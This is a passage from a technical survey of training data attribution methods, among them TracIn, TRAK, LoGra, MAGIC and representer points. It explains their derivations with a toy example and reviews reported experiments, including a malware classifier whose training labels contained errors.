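About 99.7% of the entries in the random matrix in step 3 were zero, which made the multiplication faster. The matrix in step 4 had about 1/390 as many entries as the original. Scoring all 2.3 million files took about an hour and a half on one rented server. A second run with a different random matrix gave almost the same scores, with a correlation of 0.9995.

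### What the malware study found

The labels came from an automatic tool that compares files with signatures of known malware. Such tools rarely flag clean files as malware, but they miss much new malware. Wojnowicz and colleagues wanted to know which of the 2,342,274 training files a human analyst should check first.

They tested the scores by deleting about 10% of the training files, refitting the model and measuring its accuracy on 562,066 other files. Random deletion lowered accuracy from 99.47% to 99.45%. Deleting the same number of high-scoring files lowered it to 90.24%.

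These figures are for a lasso logistic regression, which penalizes large coefficients. The derivation assumes no penalty, and the researchers warn that ignoring one could badly distort the scores, so it is encouraging that they still found files that mattered. But random deletion is an easy baseline to beat. Deleting the files with the largest residuals might also have done a lot of damage, and the researchers did not test this. The test labels presumably contained the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels, so a small part of the drop could come from the model no longer reproducing those mistakes.

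The evidence on mislabeling is more direct. Among the 1% of files with the highest influence scores, every file on which the model and the label disagreed was labeled clean but classified by the model as malicious, as one would expect if the labeling tool had missed malware. Software vendors' reputations also suggested mislabeling. About 31% of ordinary files labeled clean came from highly trusted vendors, compared with only 5% of the most influential files labeled clean.

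The researchers inspected the ten most influential of these disagreements by hand. Eight were suspicious or malicious, including a bulk mailer that used hijacked computers to send up to 500,000 emails an hour and an infected video editor that had passed four companies' virus scans. The other two, an encryption installer and a printer driver, were legitimate. Ten files is a small sample, and it came from the model's apparent errors, not from the highest-scoring files overall. Still, restricting the search to the top 1% gives an analyst a useful place to start, because it cut the number of disagreements to check from 1,780 to 133.

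### TRAK: gradients as features

Influence sketching needs a regression on fixed features. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, applied Pregibon's formula and random projection to neural networks, and brought back the test example. They approximate the trained network by a straight line around its final parameters. The network then behaves like a logistic regression in which each example's gradient takes the place of its features. (This is the gradient of the model's output, not of its loss.) After projecting the gradients, they compute

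score of z = φ(test)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p)

where φ is a projected gradient, Φ is the table of all the projected training gradients, and p is the probability that the model gives to z's correct answer. They average the result over several models, each trained on a random part of the data. For some tasks they also set small scores to zero.

The formula leaves out the leverage correction. In an ablation on pictures of cats and dogs, accuracy was measured as the rank correlation between the behavior the scores predict and the behavior of models retrained on random halves of the data. Accuracy was 0.499 with or without the correction, but fell to 0.056 without the inverse matrix.

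On a question-answering task with the language model BERT, TRAK scored 0.416 in 640 minutes of computing on one graphics card, while influence functions scored 0.114 in 18,000 minutes. The comparison favors TRAK because the influence functions covered only the last layer. Averaging over several models also matters a good deal, but training ten or a hundred large language models is infeasible. Checkpoints from fewer training runs can partly replace the extra models. On a set of small images, 100 checkpoints from five runs scored 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate models.

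For mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, Park and colleagues compressed each gradient to 4,000 numbers, a factor of 75,000. They picked 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning, removed the 500 highest-scoring texts for each, and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on those facts fell by 34%. Removing the texts that stated the facts instead lowered it by only 12%.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) derives the errors in TRAK's scores mathematically. Both the linear approximation and the projection can cause errors as large as the effects themselves, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Large effects usually remain distinguishable from small ones unless the projection compresses too much. Projecting d parameters to k numbers shrinks an example's effect on itself to about k/d of its original size, but shrinks its effect on unrelated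 examples only to about √(k/d).

They also ran simulations with 200 parameters, comparing the 5th percentile of examples' effects on themselves with the 95th percentile of their effects on unrelated examples. The first was 1.66 times the second without approximation, 1.11 times with 100 projected dimensions, and 0.42 times with 20, where the two groups of effects overlapped heavily.

This tenfold compression is far less than the factor of 75,000 that worked for mT5. The proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, and real gradients may vary in far fewer directions than they have entries. The safest use of projected scores is to find a group of influential examples without relying on their ranking.

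### Scoring data for large language models

For models with billions of parameters, the random matrix becomes impractically large. Projecting the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would take a 128-terabyte matrix. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, reduced this to about 1 gigabyte with a method called LoGra.

LoGra compresses a layer's gradient without first building it in full. For one token, each entry in the gradient of the layer's weights is the product of one input to the layer and the gradient at one of its outputs. LoGra therefore projects the inputs and the output gradients separately, multiplies each number in one projection by each number in the other, and adds up the results over the tokens. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million weights, but projecting each side to 64 numbers reduces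 the gradient to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers.

Choe and colleagues used LoGra to score a billion tokens of web text for Llama3-8B-Instruct. They estimate that EK-FAC would have needed 11,300 hours on an A100 processor for 256 queries, because it recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries. LoGra computes the gradients once, which takes about 59 hours at the reported speed, and saves their projections. It then compares gradients about 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC, so the 256 queries take around two hours. In retraining tests on small models, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than TRAK.

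Storing the projected gradients took 3.5 terabytes, and disk space limited the experiment to a billion tokens. At the same rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion pretraining tokens would need more than 50,000 terabytes.

Later methods therefore compress further. LoRIF, by Li and colleagues, approximates each layer's small table of projected gradients by the product of a few columns and rows. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which used LoRIF to trace a model's loss of safety to its training data, kept one column and one row, cutting 1,024 numbers per layer to 64. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) proposes one-bit projections. GraSS, a 2025 method, discards part of each gradient before projecting the rest.

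*dattri-LLM* gives the clearest figures on what projection costs in accuracy. In the replayed training runs described earlier, its developers also tested EK-FAC with LoGra-style projection to 64 numbers on each side:

| Model | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, projected | Time, full | Time, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.664 | 0.699 | 17 s | 15 s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.434 | 0.420 | 447 s | 50 s |
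| OLMo-3-7B | 0.402 | 0.303 | 3,444 s | 126 s |

Projection made little difference to accuracy on the two smaller models. On the largest, it was 27 times as fast but lost a quarter of the accuracy, again in a single run. Projection also saves memory. For a 3-billion-parameter model, EK-FAC used 12.9 gigabytes in *dattri-LLM* with projection and 73.7 gigabytes in Kronfluence, a library that doesn't use projection.

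Someone has to run each training example through the model once, but afterwards anyone with the stored projections and the gradient of the query can compute the scores without the training data. Several data holders could project their own gradients separately, as long as they all used the same random matrix, but the store would still contain a record computed from every example.

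## How TracIn credits examples during training

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues at Google introduced TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). TracIn follows the training run from the beginning, whereas influence functions start from the finished model. Each time a training step uses an example, the test loss changes slightly, and TracIn adds that change to the example's score.

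### Dividing up the fall in test loss

The ideal version of TracIn assumes that every training step uses exactly one example. If θₜ stands for the parameters just before step t, then

ideal credit of z = sum of [L(test, θₜ) − L(test, θₜ₊₁)] over the steps t that used z

A positive credit means that the steps on z lowered the test loss overall. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with a positive credit proponents and those with a negative credit opponents. Koh and Liang called them "helpful" and "harmful". The more neutral "proponent" and "opponent" are better when the test example is mislabeled, because lowering the loss on a wrong label isn't very helpful.

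The credits of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in test loss. Each step used one example, so the sum counts every step once and equals L(θ₀) − L(θ₁) + L(θ₁) − L(θ₂) and so on. The intermediate losses cancel, leaving the loss at the start minus the loss at the end. By contrast, influence-function scores always sum to zero at the minimum of the training loss, because the training gradients cancel there.

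For the three-point example, suppose training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1 and visits z1, z2 and z3 once each, in that order. The test loss starts at 0.5.

| Step | θ afterwards | Test loss afterwards | Ideal credit | First-order credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 = (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| z2 = (2, 2) | 0.46 | 0.146 | 0.259 | 0.324 |
| z3 = (1, 4) | 0.814 | 0.017 | 0.129 | 0.191 |

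The ideal credits sum to 0.483, the fall from 0.5 to 0.017. The last column comes from the first of three approximations that make the method usable.

### Three approximations

The ideal version is impractical because someone would have to choose the test example before training and measure its loss at every step. The first-order version replaces these measurements with gradients. For a small step, the test loss changes by roughly the test gradient times the change in the parameters. Gradient descent changes the parameters by −η times the training example's gradient, where η (eta) is the step size. The fall in test loss is therefore about η ∇L(test)·∇L(z), and adding this up gives

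TracIn score of z = sum of ηₜ ∇L(test, θₜ)·∇L(z, θₜ) over the steps t that used z

The score is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step that reduces the loss on z also reduces the test loss. With the approximation, the credits no longer add up to the exact total. In the toy run, the first-order credits sum to 0.615, more than the entire loss at the start, because the formula doesn't account for how the test loss flattens as θ approaches 1. Smaller steps reduce the error. Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters and found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in test loss at each step.

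Real training steps use a batch of examples, and the ideal definition doesn't work for batches because there is no obvious way to split one change in loss between several examples. The first-order version allows a split because the step follows the average of the batch's gradients. Each of the b examples in the batch gets 1/b times its own term. If the first toy step used all three examples together, z1 would get 0.033 and the other two 0.133 each. The sound example and the typing error get equal credit because their gradients at θ = 0 are both −4. The credits add up to 0.3, but the loss actually falls by 0.255, because the minibatch version ignores the overlap between the effects of examples in the same batch.

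It also requires the parameters at every step and a record of which examples were in each batch. Pruthi and colleagues therefore proposed TracInCP, which uses only saved checkpoints. At each one, it scores every training example:

TracInCP score of z = sum of ηᵢ ∇L(test, θᵢ)·∇L(z, θᵢ) over the checkpoints i

The derivation assumes that training visited each example once between checkpoints, with a constant step size, and that the gradients at the next checkpoint are close to those when the example was used. This approximation can be crude. With a single checkpoint at the end of the toy run, where θ = 0.814, the scores are 0.003, 0.014 and 0.059. They add up to less than a sixth of the true fall, and z3 ranks first instead of z2.

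TracInCP also ignores the order of the examples within the run. Pruthi and colleagues see this as an improvement, because another run would shuffle the data differently. Ignoring the order also means that the formula gives a score to any example, including one the model never saw. For an unseen example, the score estimates what a training step on it would have done. A high TracInCP score is therefore not evidence that a document was in the training data.

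The choice of checkpoints affects how well TracIn works. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates at the very beginning and the gradients are tiny after convergence. On the digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did. Which checkpoint works better can also depend on the class. In an image classifier with some wrong labels, the ranking from the 30th checkpoint was better for finding mislabeled deer and frogs, while the ranking from the 150th was better for finding mislabeled trucks, probably because the model learned these classes at different times.

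In practice, many people use very few checkpoints. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) uses three, chosen where the validation loss had dropped substantially, and only the gradients of the final layer. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports results for "TracIn" with the final checkpoint alone. So does *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2026), which used TracIn after an influence-function calculation failed. With only the final checkpoint, the score is an influence function without the inverse Hessian, up to a constant factor, and no longer contains any information about the path of training, which TracIn was meant to capture.

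### Credit is different from the effect of removal

TracIn counts z3 as a proponent, with an ideal credit of 0.129, but z3 is harmful by the leave-one-out measure, with an effect of −0.125. Both numbers are correct. During the short run, θ was still below 1, and z3 pulled it up towards the value that suits the test example. In the fully trained model, θ is 1.5, which is too high because of z3.

Some of the disagreement comes from the length of the run. In a second pass through the data, z3 would push θ past 1 and earn −0.017, and after four passes its total would be −0.062. But credit and removal differ even when the length is the same, as the middle column shows:

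| Example | Ideal credit | Rise in test loss if this run skips it | Leave-one-out effect after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0.095 | 0.012 | +0.055 |
| z2 | 0.259 | 0.113 | +1.0 |
| z3 | 0.129 | 0.129 | −0.125 |

Skipping z1 would barely change the final loss, even though its step lowered the loss by 0.095, because the later steps on z2 and z3 would make up most of the difference. Credit equals the effect of removal only for the example used in the last step. Credit also depends on the order of the examples. If z3 came first, its credit would be 0.320 instead of 0.129.

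TracIn describes how training examples contributed to the fall in loss during one particular run, whereas the leave-one-out effect describes how the model would have differed without a given example. A developer who wants to know when a model learned a skill may well prefer TracIn. A publisher who wants to know whether a model could have written a passage without its books needs an estimate of the effect of removing them.

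TracIn handles near-duplicates better than leave-one-out scores, which undervalue them, as the two copies of z2 showed earlier. Pruthi and colleagues make the same objection to leave-one-out. Removing both copies from full training would raise the test loss by 1.08, far more than their separate leave-one-out scores suggest. If the short run visits z1, the two copies and then z3, the copies receive 0.259 and 0.093, so TracIn does record that this data point contributed much of the drop in test loss. The split between them is arbitrary, since whichever copy comes first gets nearly three times as much credit. TracInCP avoids this by giving identical examples identical scores.

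### How well it finds wrong labels

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn mainly on finding mislabeled data. They trained ResNet-56, an image network, on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection. For 10% of the pictures, they changed the label to the wrong class that an earlier model had scored highest, which lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. They then ranked the pictures by self-influence. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with under 50% for influence functions and for representer points, a method that splits a prediction into one term per training example.

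All three methods used only the network's last layer, so the experiment doesn't show how they compare on whole networks. TracIn also had the advantage of using nine checkpoints, while the other methods used only the end of training. By then the network had fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, and a fitted example has a small gradient. The earlier checkpoints were probably decisive because the network had not yet fitted many of the wrong labels.

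A second experiment, on handwritten digits, applied both TracIn and influence functions to all the parameters, and TracIn again found more of the errors. The comparison is hard to interpret because the approximation of the inverse Hessian used for influence functions was noisy and sometimes failed to converge. Computing TracIn at every step instead of at checkpoints found the errors slightly faster.

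These tests also don't check whether TracIn can link a prediction to the right training examples, which is most of what attribution is for. When the training and test examples are the same, TracInCP multiplies a gradient by itself, so the score is the squared size of the gradient, added up over the checkpoints. In the toy run, z3 has a self-influence of 1.015 at the final checkpoint, compared with 0.055 for z2 and 0.003 for z1. Self-influence is a good way to find examples that the model struggled to fit.

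Pruthi and colleagues offer only illustrations of such links. One of their models sorted Wikipedia entries into categories, and they looked for the opponents of its correct prediction that Manuel Azaña, a prime minister of Spain, was an office holder. The top three were entries labeled "artist": a Renaissance poet who was also a politician, a boy-band singer who went into politics, and an Irish musician whose father was a politician. Such entries could plausibly pull the model towards the wrong category. To get such a clear list, they first had to remove the training examples that the model misclassified, because their large gradients made them strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated predictions.

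### Carrying each step's effect to the end of training

TracIn measures a training step's effect when it happens and ignores how later steps change that effect. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe the connection between TracInCP and the effect of removing an example from the training data as unclear. They propose an alternative, SOURCE, that corrects for the later steps.

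If one step shifts the parameters by Δ, the gradient at the next step also changes, and the shift becomes (I − ηH)Δ, where H is the curvature of the loss on the next batch. In the toy run, the step on z1 raised θ by 0.1. The step on z2 multiplied that shift by 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6, and the step on z3 multiplied it by 0.9, leaving 0.054. Skipping z1 would therefore lower the final θ from 0.814 to 0.760.

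Unrolling traces an example's effect exactly through every training step of a neural network, which normally requires keeping the parameters from each step. According to Bae and colleagues, nobody had done this for a model with more than 300,000 parameters. SOURCE instead divides the run into a few segments. It uses checkpoints to estimate an average gradient and an average curvature for each segment, then calculates the combined effect of that segment's steps with a single formula. Early parameter changes fade almost completely in directions of high curvature but persist in flat ones. With one segment and a fully trained model, the result is close to an ordinary influence function with damping, but the damping constant follows from the step size and the number of steps instead of being set by hand.

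Bae and colleagues retrained networks of up to 120 million parameters (GPT-2) on random subsets of the data and compared the results with each method's predictions. For scores computed from a single training run, SOURCE did better than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions. Whether TracIn did better than influence functions depended on the training. TracIn did better in two tests with corrupted data and only three passes through it, as expected, because influence functions assume that training has converged. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example. With the six checkpoints used here, SOURCE took about six times as much computing as influence functions.

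*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) replaces these averages with an exact calculation. It gives each training example a weight and computes how the final test loss responds to a tiny change in each weight, accounting for every step of training. This derivative is called a metagradient. The REPLAY algorithm computes it by working backwards through the training run without keeping every intermediate state in memory. A single backward pass scores every training example for one test example.

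MAGIC applies to one specific model, trained from fixed starting parameters with its data in a fixed order. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining under the same conditions. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a small image network on CIFAR-10, where the best earlier methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, it was 0.97 on fine-tuning data, where the earlier methods did no better than chance. These are by far the best attribution results for deep networks, although fixing the random choices removes error that no attribution method could have predicted.

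Like an influence function, MAGIC extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight to its full removal. In the toy run, it would put the effects of skipping z1, z2 and z3 at 0.010, 0.060 and 0.066, while the actual effects are 0.012, 0.113 and 0.129. Here too, the error shrinks as the dataset grows. A bigger practical problem is that many standard training procedures respond erratically to small changes in the weights, so developers have to modify those procedures before training. Each test example also needs its own metagradient, which takes about as much computation as training the model, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). This is practical when a single overall measure of performance matters, as in *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to estimate how much each recorded demonstration helps or hurts a robot's performance on a target task. It is much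 less practical for explaining thousands of separate answers.

### Scoring during the training run

Other researchers kept TracIn's method of adding up credit across training steps but improved how each step's credit is calculated. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings. A member's share is the average amount they add when they join, taken over all the smaller groups they could join. Applying this rule to a whole training run requires retraining on huge numbers of subsets of the data, so Wang and colleagues applied it to each training step separately and added up the shares.

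With a first-order approximation, the result is Pruthi and colleagues' first-order TracIn. (Wang and colleagues call this "TracIN-Ideal", although the original paper uses that name for the version that measures the actual losses.) Wang and colleagues also derived a second-order version, which includes the curvature of the test loss and lowers an example's share when others in its batch push in the same direction. If the toy run takes all three examples in one batch, this version lowers their shares from 0.033, 0.133 and 0.133 to 0.028, 0.113 and 0.113, which add up to the actual fall in test loss of 0.255.

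The calculation takes place during training, without checkpoints. In a simple layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients equals the dot product of their inputs multiplied by the dot product of their gradients at the layer's output. Training already computes these inputs and output gradients, so the program never has to build a separate gradient for each example. Wang and colleagues adapted this trick from software for differentially private training. With it, first-order scoring barely slowed GPT-2's training, and second-order scoring made training take about twice as long.

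In a 10-billion-token sample of the Pile, a training corpus, about 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores. Training without these texts took around 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. The scores also changed during training, which a method based on the final model would miss. For a test text about mathematics, general web pages helped at the start of training, then briefly did harm, and finally had almost no effect.

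Another test used a Wikipedia article about a musician and new texts that GPT-4 wrote on similar topics. With first-order scores, the article ranked 146th on average among about 320,000 training texts, compared with 292nd for influence functions and about 20,900th for a search based on shared words. The test used only one article, but it examined links between different texts, which the experiments with wrong labels did not.

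The method needs the test examples before training starts, so it can't explain an answer that a user questions a year later. Wang and colleagues suggest using checkpoints in that case, although they criticize TracInCP because its results depend heavily on the choice of checkpoints. *Traceprop* (2026) proposes saving a compressed gradient of every example during training so that it can be used to answer later questions. The formulas also assume plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each parameter's step size using past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends the approach to Adam, and *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) proposes a similar correction for AdamW, a common variant.

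### What TracIn needs

TracInCP needs the checkpoints, the step sizes, the loss function, the test example and the training example to be scored. Pruthi and colleagues got similar results when they weighted all checkpoints equally, so the exact step sizes may matter little. The step-by-step version also needs a record of the batches. A differentially private run has the same inputs, but every step also includes random noise that doesn't come from any training example.

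TracIn needs one gradient per training example at each checkpoint, so nine checkpoints and 50,000 pictures require 450,000 gradients. Random projection reduces storage here too. For a classifier trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, Pruthi and colleagues used three checkpoints and reduced each gradient to 1,472 numbers.

Anyone with a training example, the checkpoints and the test example can compute the training example's TracInCP score without seeing any other training data. An influence function also requires an estimate of curvature over the rest of the training data.

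## How representer points split a prediction among training examples

Representer point selection expresses a model's output as a sum with one term for each training example. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from kernel methods, which predict from a new input's similarity to each training input. Representer points divide up the finished prediction, whereas influence functions estimate what would change without an example, and TracIn adds up changes during training.

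### The theorem and its proof

The earlier layers of a classifier turn each input into a list of numbers called features, written f here. The last layer multiplies the features by a table of weights W to get a score for each class, and a final activation function turns the scores into probabilities. The theorem concerns the scores before that activation, and it has two conditions. The training objective must include an L2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the last layer's squared weights to the average loss. Training must also have reached a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss plus the penalty is zero. Then

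output for the test example = sum of αᵢ f(zᵢ)·f(test) over the n training examples

αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) × (slope of zᵢ's loss with respect to its own output)

Each term of the sum is a representer value.

The proof is short. At a stationary point, the gradient with respect to W is zero:

(1/n) × (sum of the examples' loss gradients) + 2λW = 0

The output for zᵢ is W times f(zᵢ), so by the chain rule its loss gradient is the slope of the loss times f(zᵢ). Solving for W gives the weights as a sum over the training examples, W = sum of αᵢ f(zᵢ). Multiplying both sides by f(test) gives the theorem.

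The decomposition needs the penalty because, without it, the training gradients cancel at the minimum and the equation contains no W to solve for. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and αᵢ measures how strongly a training example pulls against it. An example that the model fits badly has a steep loss and so a large αᵢ, whatever the test example is. To receive a large share of the prediction, the example also needs a large second factor, f(zᵢ)·f(test), which occurs when the network represents the training and test examples similarly.

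### Excitatory and inhibitory examples

Each training example has a separate αᵢ for each class. Yeh and colleagues call an example excitatory if it raises a class's score and inhibitory if it lowers that score. Inhibitory examples typically look like the test example but have a different label, so they can help explain why a model did not choose a class.

In one case, an image network misclassified 15 of the 181 antelopes in the test set, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the strongest inhibitory examples for "antelope" included the same four training images. These showed antelopes with other animals, such as an elephant or a zebra, and were labeled as the other animal. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appeared with a large object. They suggested cleaning the data or allowing several labels per image.

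This is a plausible account of the low antelope score, but it doesn't explain why the network predicted deer. Relabeling the four images and retraining would test it. It would also help to check whether the same images rank high for antelopes that the network classified correctly, because if they do, they would explain little about the mistakes.

### A share is not a removal effect

In the toy model, the only feature is x itself. Adding the penalty λθ² with λ = 0.5 lowers the best θ from 1.5 to 1. The model then fits z1 and z2 perfectly and misses z3 by 3. Dividing each error by 2λn = 3 gives coefficients of 0, 0 and 1.

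| Example | αᵢ | Similarity to x = 1 | Share of the prediction | Fall in the prediction if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 = (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z2 = (2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| z3 = (1, 4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |

The model correctly predicts 1 for the test example, but the method credits the whole prediction to z3, the typing error, and none of it to z1, which is identical to the test example. This split is arithmetically correct because z3 is the only example whose loss gradient still counteracts the penalty.

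Removing z3 while keeping the total penalty unchanged lowers the prediction to 0.625, not to zero. The model no longer fits z1 and z2 perfectly, so their loss gradients now help balance the penalty's gradient, and they take shares of 0.125 and 0.5. A share describes an example's contribution to the prediction at the current weights, and removing one example changes the other examples' shares.

Camporeale (2025) overlooks this difference in *PARIS*, a method for pruning the training data of models that forecast geomagnetic storms. The method treats removing an example as setting its share to zero, and Camporeale calls the resulting change in loss "exact". In the toy model, that rule would give an output of zero without z3. For a linear layer with squared error, the exact change is easy to compute with the leverage correction from Cook's distance. With the penalty included, z3's leverage is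 1/9, so the exact change is 3 × 1/9 ÷ (1 − 1/9) = 0.375. Camporeale recomputes the coefficients after each removal and periodically retrains the network, which probably limits the damage. The method discarded up to 75% of the training data without increasing the overall error, so shares can be useful for pruning even when they estimate removal effects poorly.

### Models trained without the penalty

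Many networks have no such penalty, and retraining one with it could produce a different model. Yeh and colleagues instead keep the earlier layers fixed and fit a new, penalized last layer to the original network's predictions. A small λ keeps the new predictions close to the old ones but can slow the fitting. For the image network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the original probabilities and those rebuilt from representer values was almost 1.

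This version uses the original model's predictions instead of the training labels. The unpenalized toy model predicts 1.5, 3 and 1.5 for its three training examples. Fitting a new θ to these values with λ = 0.5 again gives θ = 1, but the shares are now 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17. z1 and z3 get equal shares because they have the same input, and the calculation no longer uses z3's incorrect label. In a network that has memorized its training labels, the predictions match the labels, so using one instead of the other matters less.

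### Speed and wrong labels

Once the last layer is fitted, scoring each training example takes one dot product. On CIFAR-10, fitting took about 7 seconds and scoring took 0.1 seconds per test image, compared with 267 seconds per test image for influence functions. On a collection of animal photographs, the times per test image were 0.19 and 173 seconds. This comparison dates from 2018, before EK-FAC and gradient projection made influence functions much faster.

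For more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, every influence score was exactly zero, because the loss is nearly flat when a model is confident. Representer values also avoided this numerical problem, because they explain the class score, which doesn't flatten in this way. However, Pruthi and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to use representer values to explain the loss on a test example.

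To test the method on wrong labels, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse pictures and trained a logistic regression with the penalty. A simulated person then checked the pictures in order of αᵢ's size. This found about as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and retraining on the corrected data gave higher test accuracy.

The result provides little evidence of how well the method divides a prediction among training examples. In logistic regression, the size of αᵢ is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to the example's label. Ranking examples by the size of αᵢ is therefore the same as ranking them by training loss, and doesn't take feature similarity into account. The evidence on language was even weaker, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) describes it as anecdotal.

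### Which model do the scores explain?

The fitted last layer belongs to a slightly different model, and the scores can depend heavily on λ. In the toy model trained on the original labels, λ = 0.05 gives shares of −1.43, −5.71 and 8.57, while λ = 1 gives 0.04, 0.17 and 0.54. Example z2 changes from strongly inhibitory to mildly excitatory, although the prediction only falls from 1.43 to 0.75.

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found the same problem in an image network. They explained one test image using four values of λ between 0.00001 and 0.1. None of the top three training images at the smallest value appeared in the lists for the other three values. Test images assigned to the same class also had nearly identical explanations. Four test images had the same top three training images in the same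 order, because differences in αᵢ outweighed differences in similarity. This makes it less surprising that the misclassified antelopes shared four images.

Their alternative, the local Jacobian expansion, needs no penalty. It moves the last layer's parameters slightly away from their trained values, then uses gradients and curvature at that nearby point to reconstruct the original parameters. Each training example's contribution is an equal share of the nearby model's output plus a term much like the example's influence-function score. In the unpenalized toy model, with 1.4 as the nearby value of θ, the contributions are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9, which add up to the original model's prediction of 1.5.

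The new explanations differed between test images and hardly changed with the size of the initial move. They were also close to those from influence functions, as expected from the formula. In a test with flipped labels, checking 40% of the images found about 60 more errors with the expansion than with the original method, an improvement of 3%. The main gain is that the scores now refer to the original model.

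The expansion only partly removes the need for a stationary point. Yeh and colleagues' method requires the model to be very close to one, which ordinary training rarely achieves, so they add a separate round of fitting. Sui and colleagues' method requires only a gradient close to zero, but they acknowledge that a model stopped early may not meet even this condition.

### What the last layer misses

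Both versions treat the earlier layers as fixed, although those layers also learned from the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe attacks on the same network and dataset in which some poisoned examples were visible in the last layer and others only in the first.

Yeh, with Taly and other colleagues, later argued against using the last layer for language models in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022). They attribute the problem to a "cancellation effect". Later layers contain features that many examples share, so those examples get large scores of opposite sign that mostly cancel. In a small news classifier, removing the opponents that TracIn found with the first layer raised the correct class's probability by 0.045 on average. Removing those it found with the last layer lowered the probability by 0.032, although removing opponents should raise it.

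The cancellation explanation has not held up well. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) found little or no correlation between the amount of cancellation in a layer and how well its scores identified harmful training data. In larger language models, early and middle attention layers often worked best. The last layer usually did badly when its scores were averaged over many validation examples, but much better when each validation example voted for the training examples to remove. For Mistral 7B, voting moved last-layer TracIn from twelfth place to first among the combinations of method and layer. At least some of the last layer's poor results therefore come from averaging its scores. These experiments used TracIn and related methods, not representer points.

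### One family of methods

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, show that most gradient-based attribution methods have the same two factors as representer points. They start from five properties that scores should have. One is that an example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other. Another is that a tiny change in the test example should not make a score jump. They prove that scores have all five properties only if they take the form

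score of zᵢ = (importance of zᵢ) × (similarity of zᵢ to the test example)

where the importance is the same for every test example and the similarity is a kernel, a dot product of some set of features. When the scores explain an output rather than a loss, the methods differ as follows:

| Method | Importance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Representer points | Loss slope in the refitted model | Dot product of last-layer features |
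| Influence functions | Loss slope in the original model | Dot product of output gradients, weighted by H⁻¹ |
| TracInCP | Loss slope at each checkpoint | Dot product of output gradients at each checkpoint |

TracInCP sums several such products, so strictly speaking, it extends the family. The theorem doesn't determine which similarity or importance to use, and the choice makes a large difference in practice.

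Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar compared the options on small image and text classifiers. For each test example, they removed up to 10% of the training data, starting with the examples that had the most negative scores, and retrained. The table gives the average rise in the model's output, where higher is better. "Tracked" means they added up each example's loss slopes during training instead of taking the slope at the end.

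| Data | Random removal | Representer points | Last-layer features, tracked | Gradients from all layers, tracked | TracInCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.50 | 2.51 | 3.44 | 3.52 | 4.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 3.26 | 2.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.15 | 0.37 | 1.34 | 2.08 | 1.59 |
| News topics | 0.19 | 0.86 | 2.14 | 2.56 | 2.18 |

Representer points did worst of the four scoring methods on every dataset. On every dataset except CIFAR-10, tracking the loss slopes during training helped more than the further step of including all the layers. Tracking includes slopes from before the model had fitted most examples, as TracIn's earlier checkpoints do. Using only the last layer, which is the usual criticism of representer points, may therefore be a smaller problem than leaving out those earlier slopes.

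### Later variants

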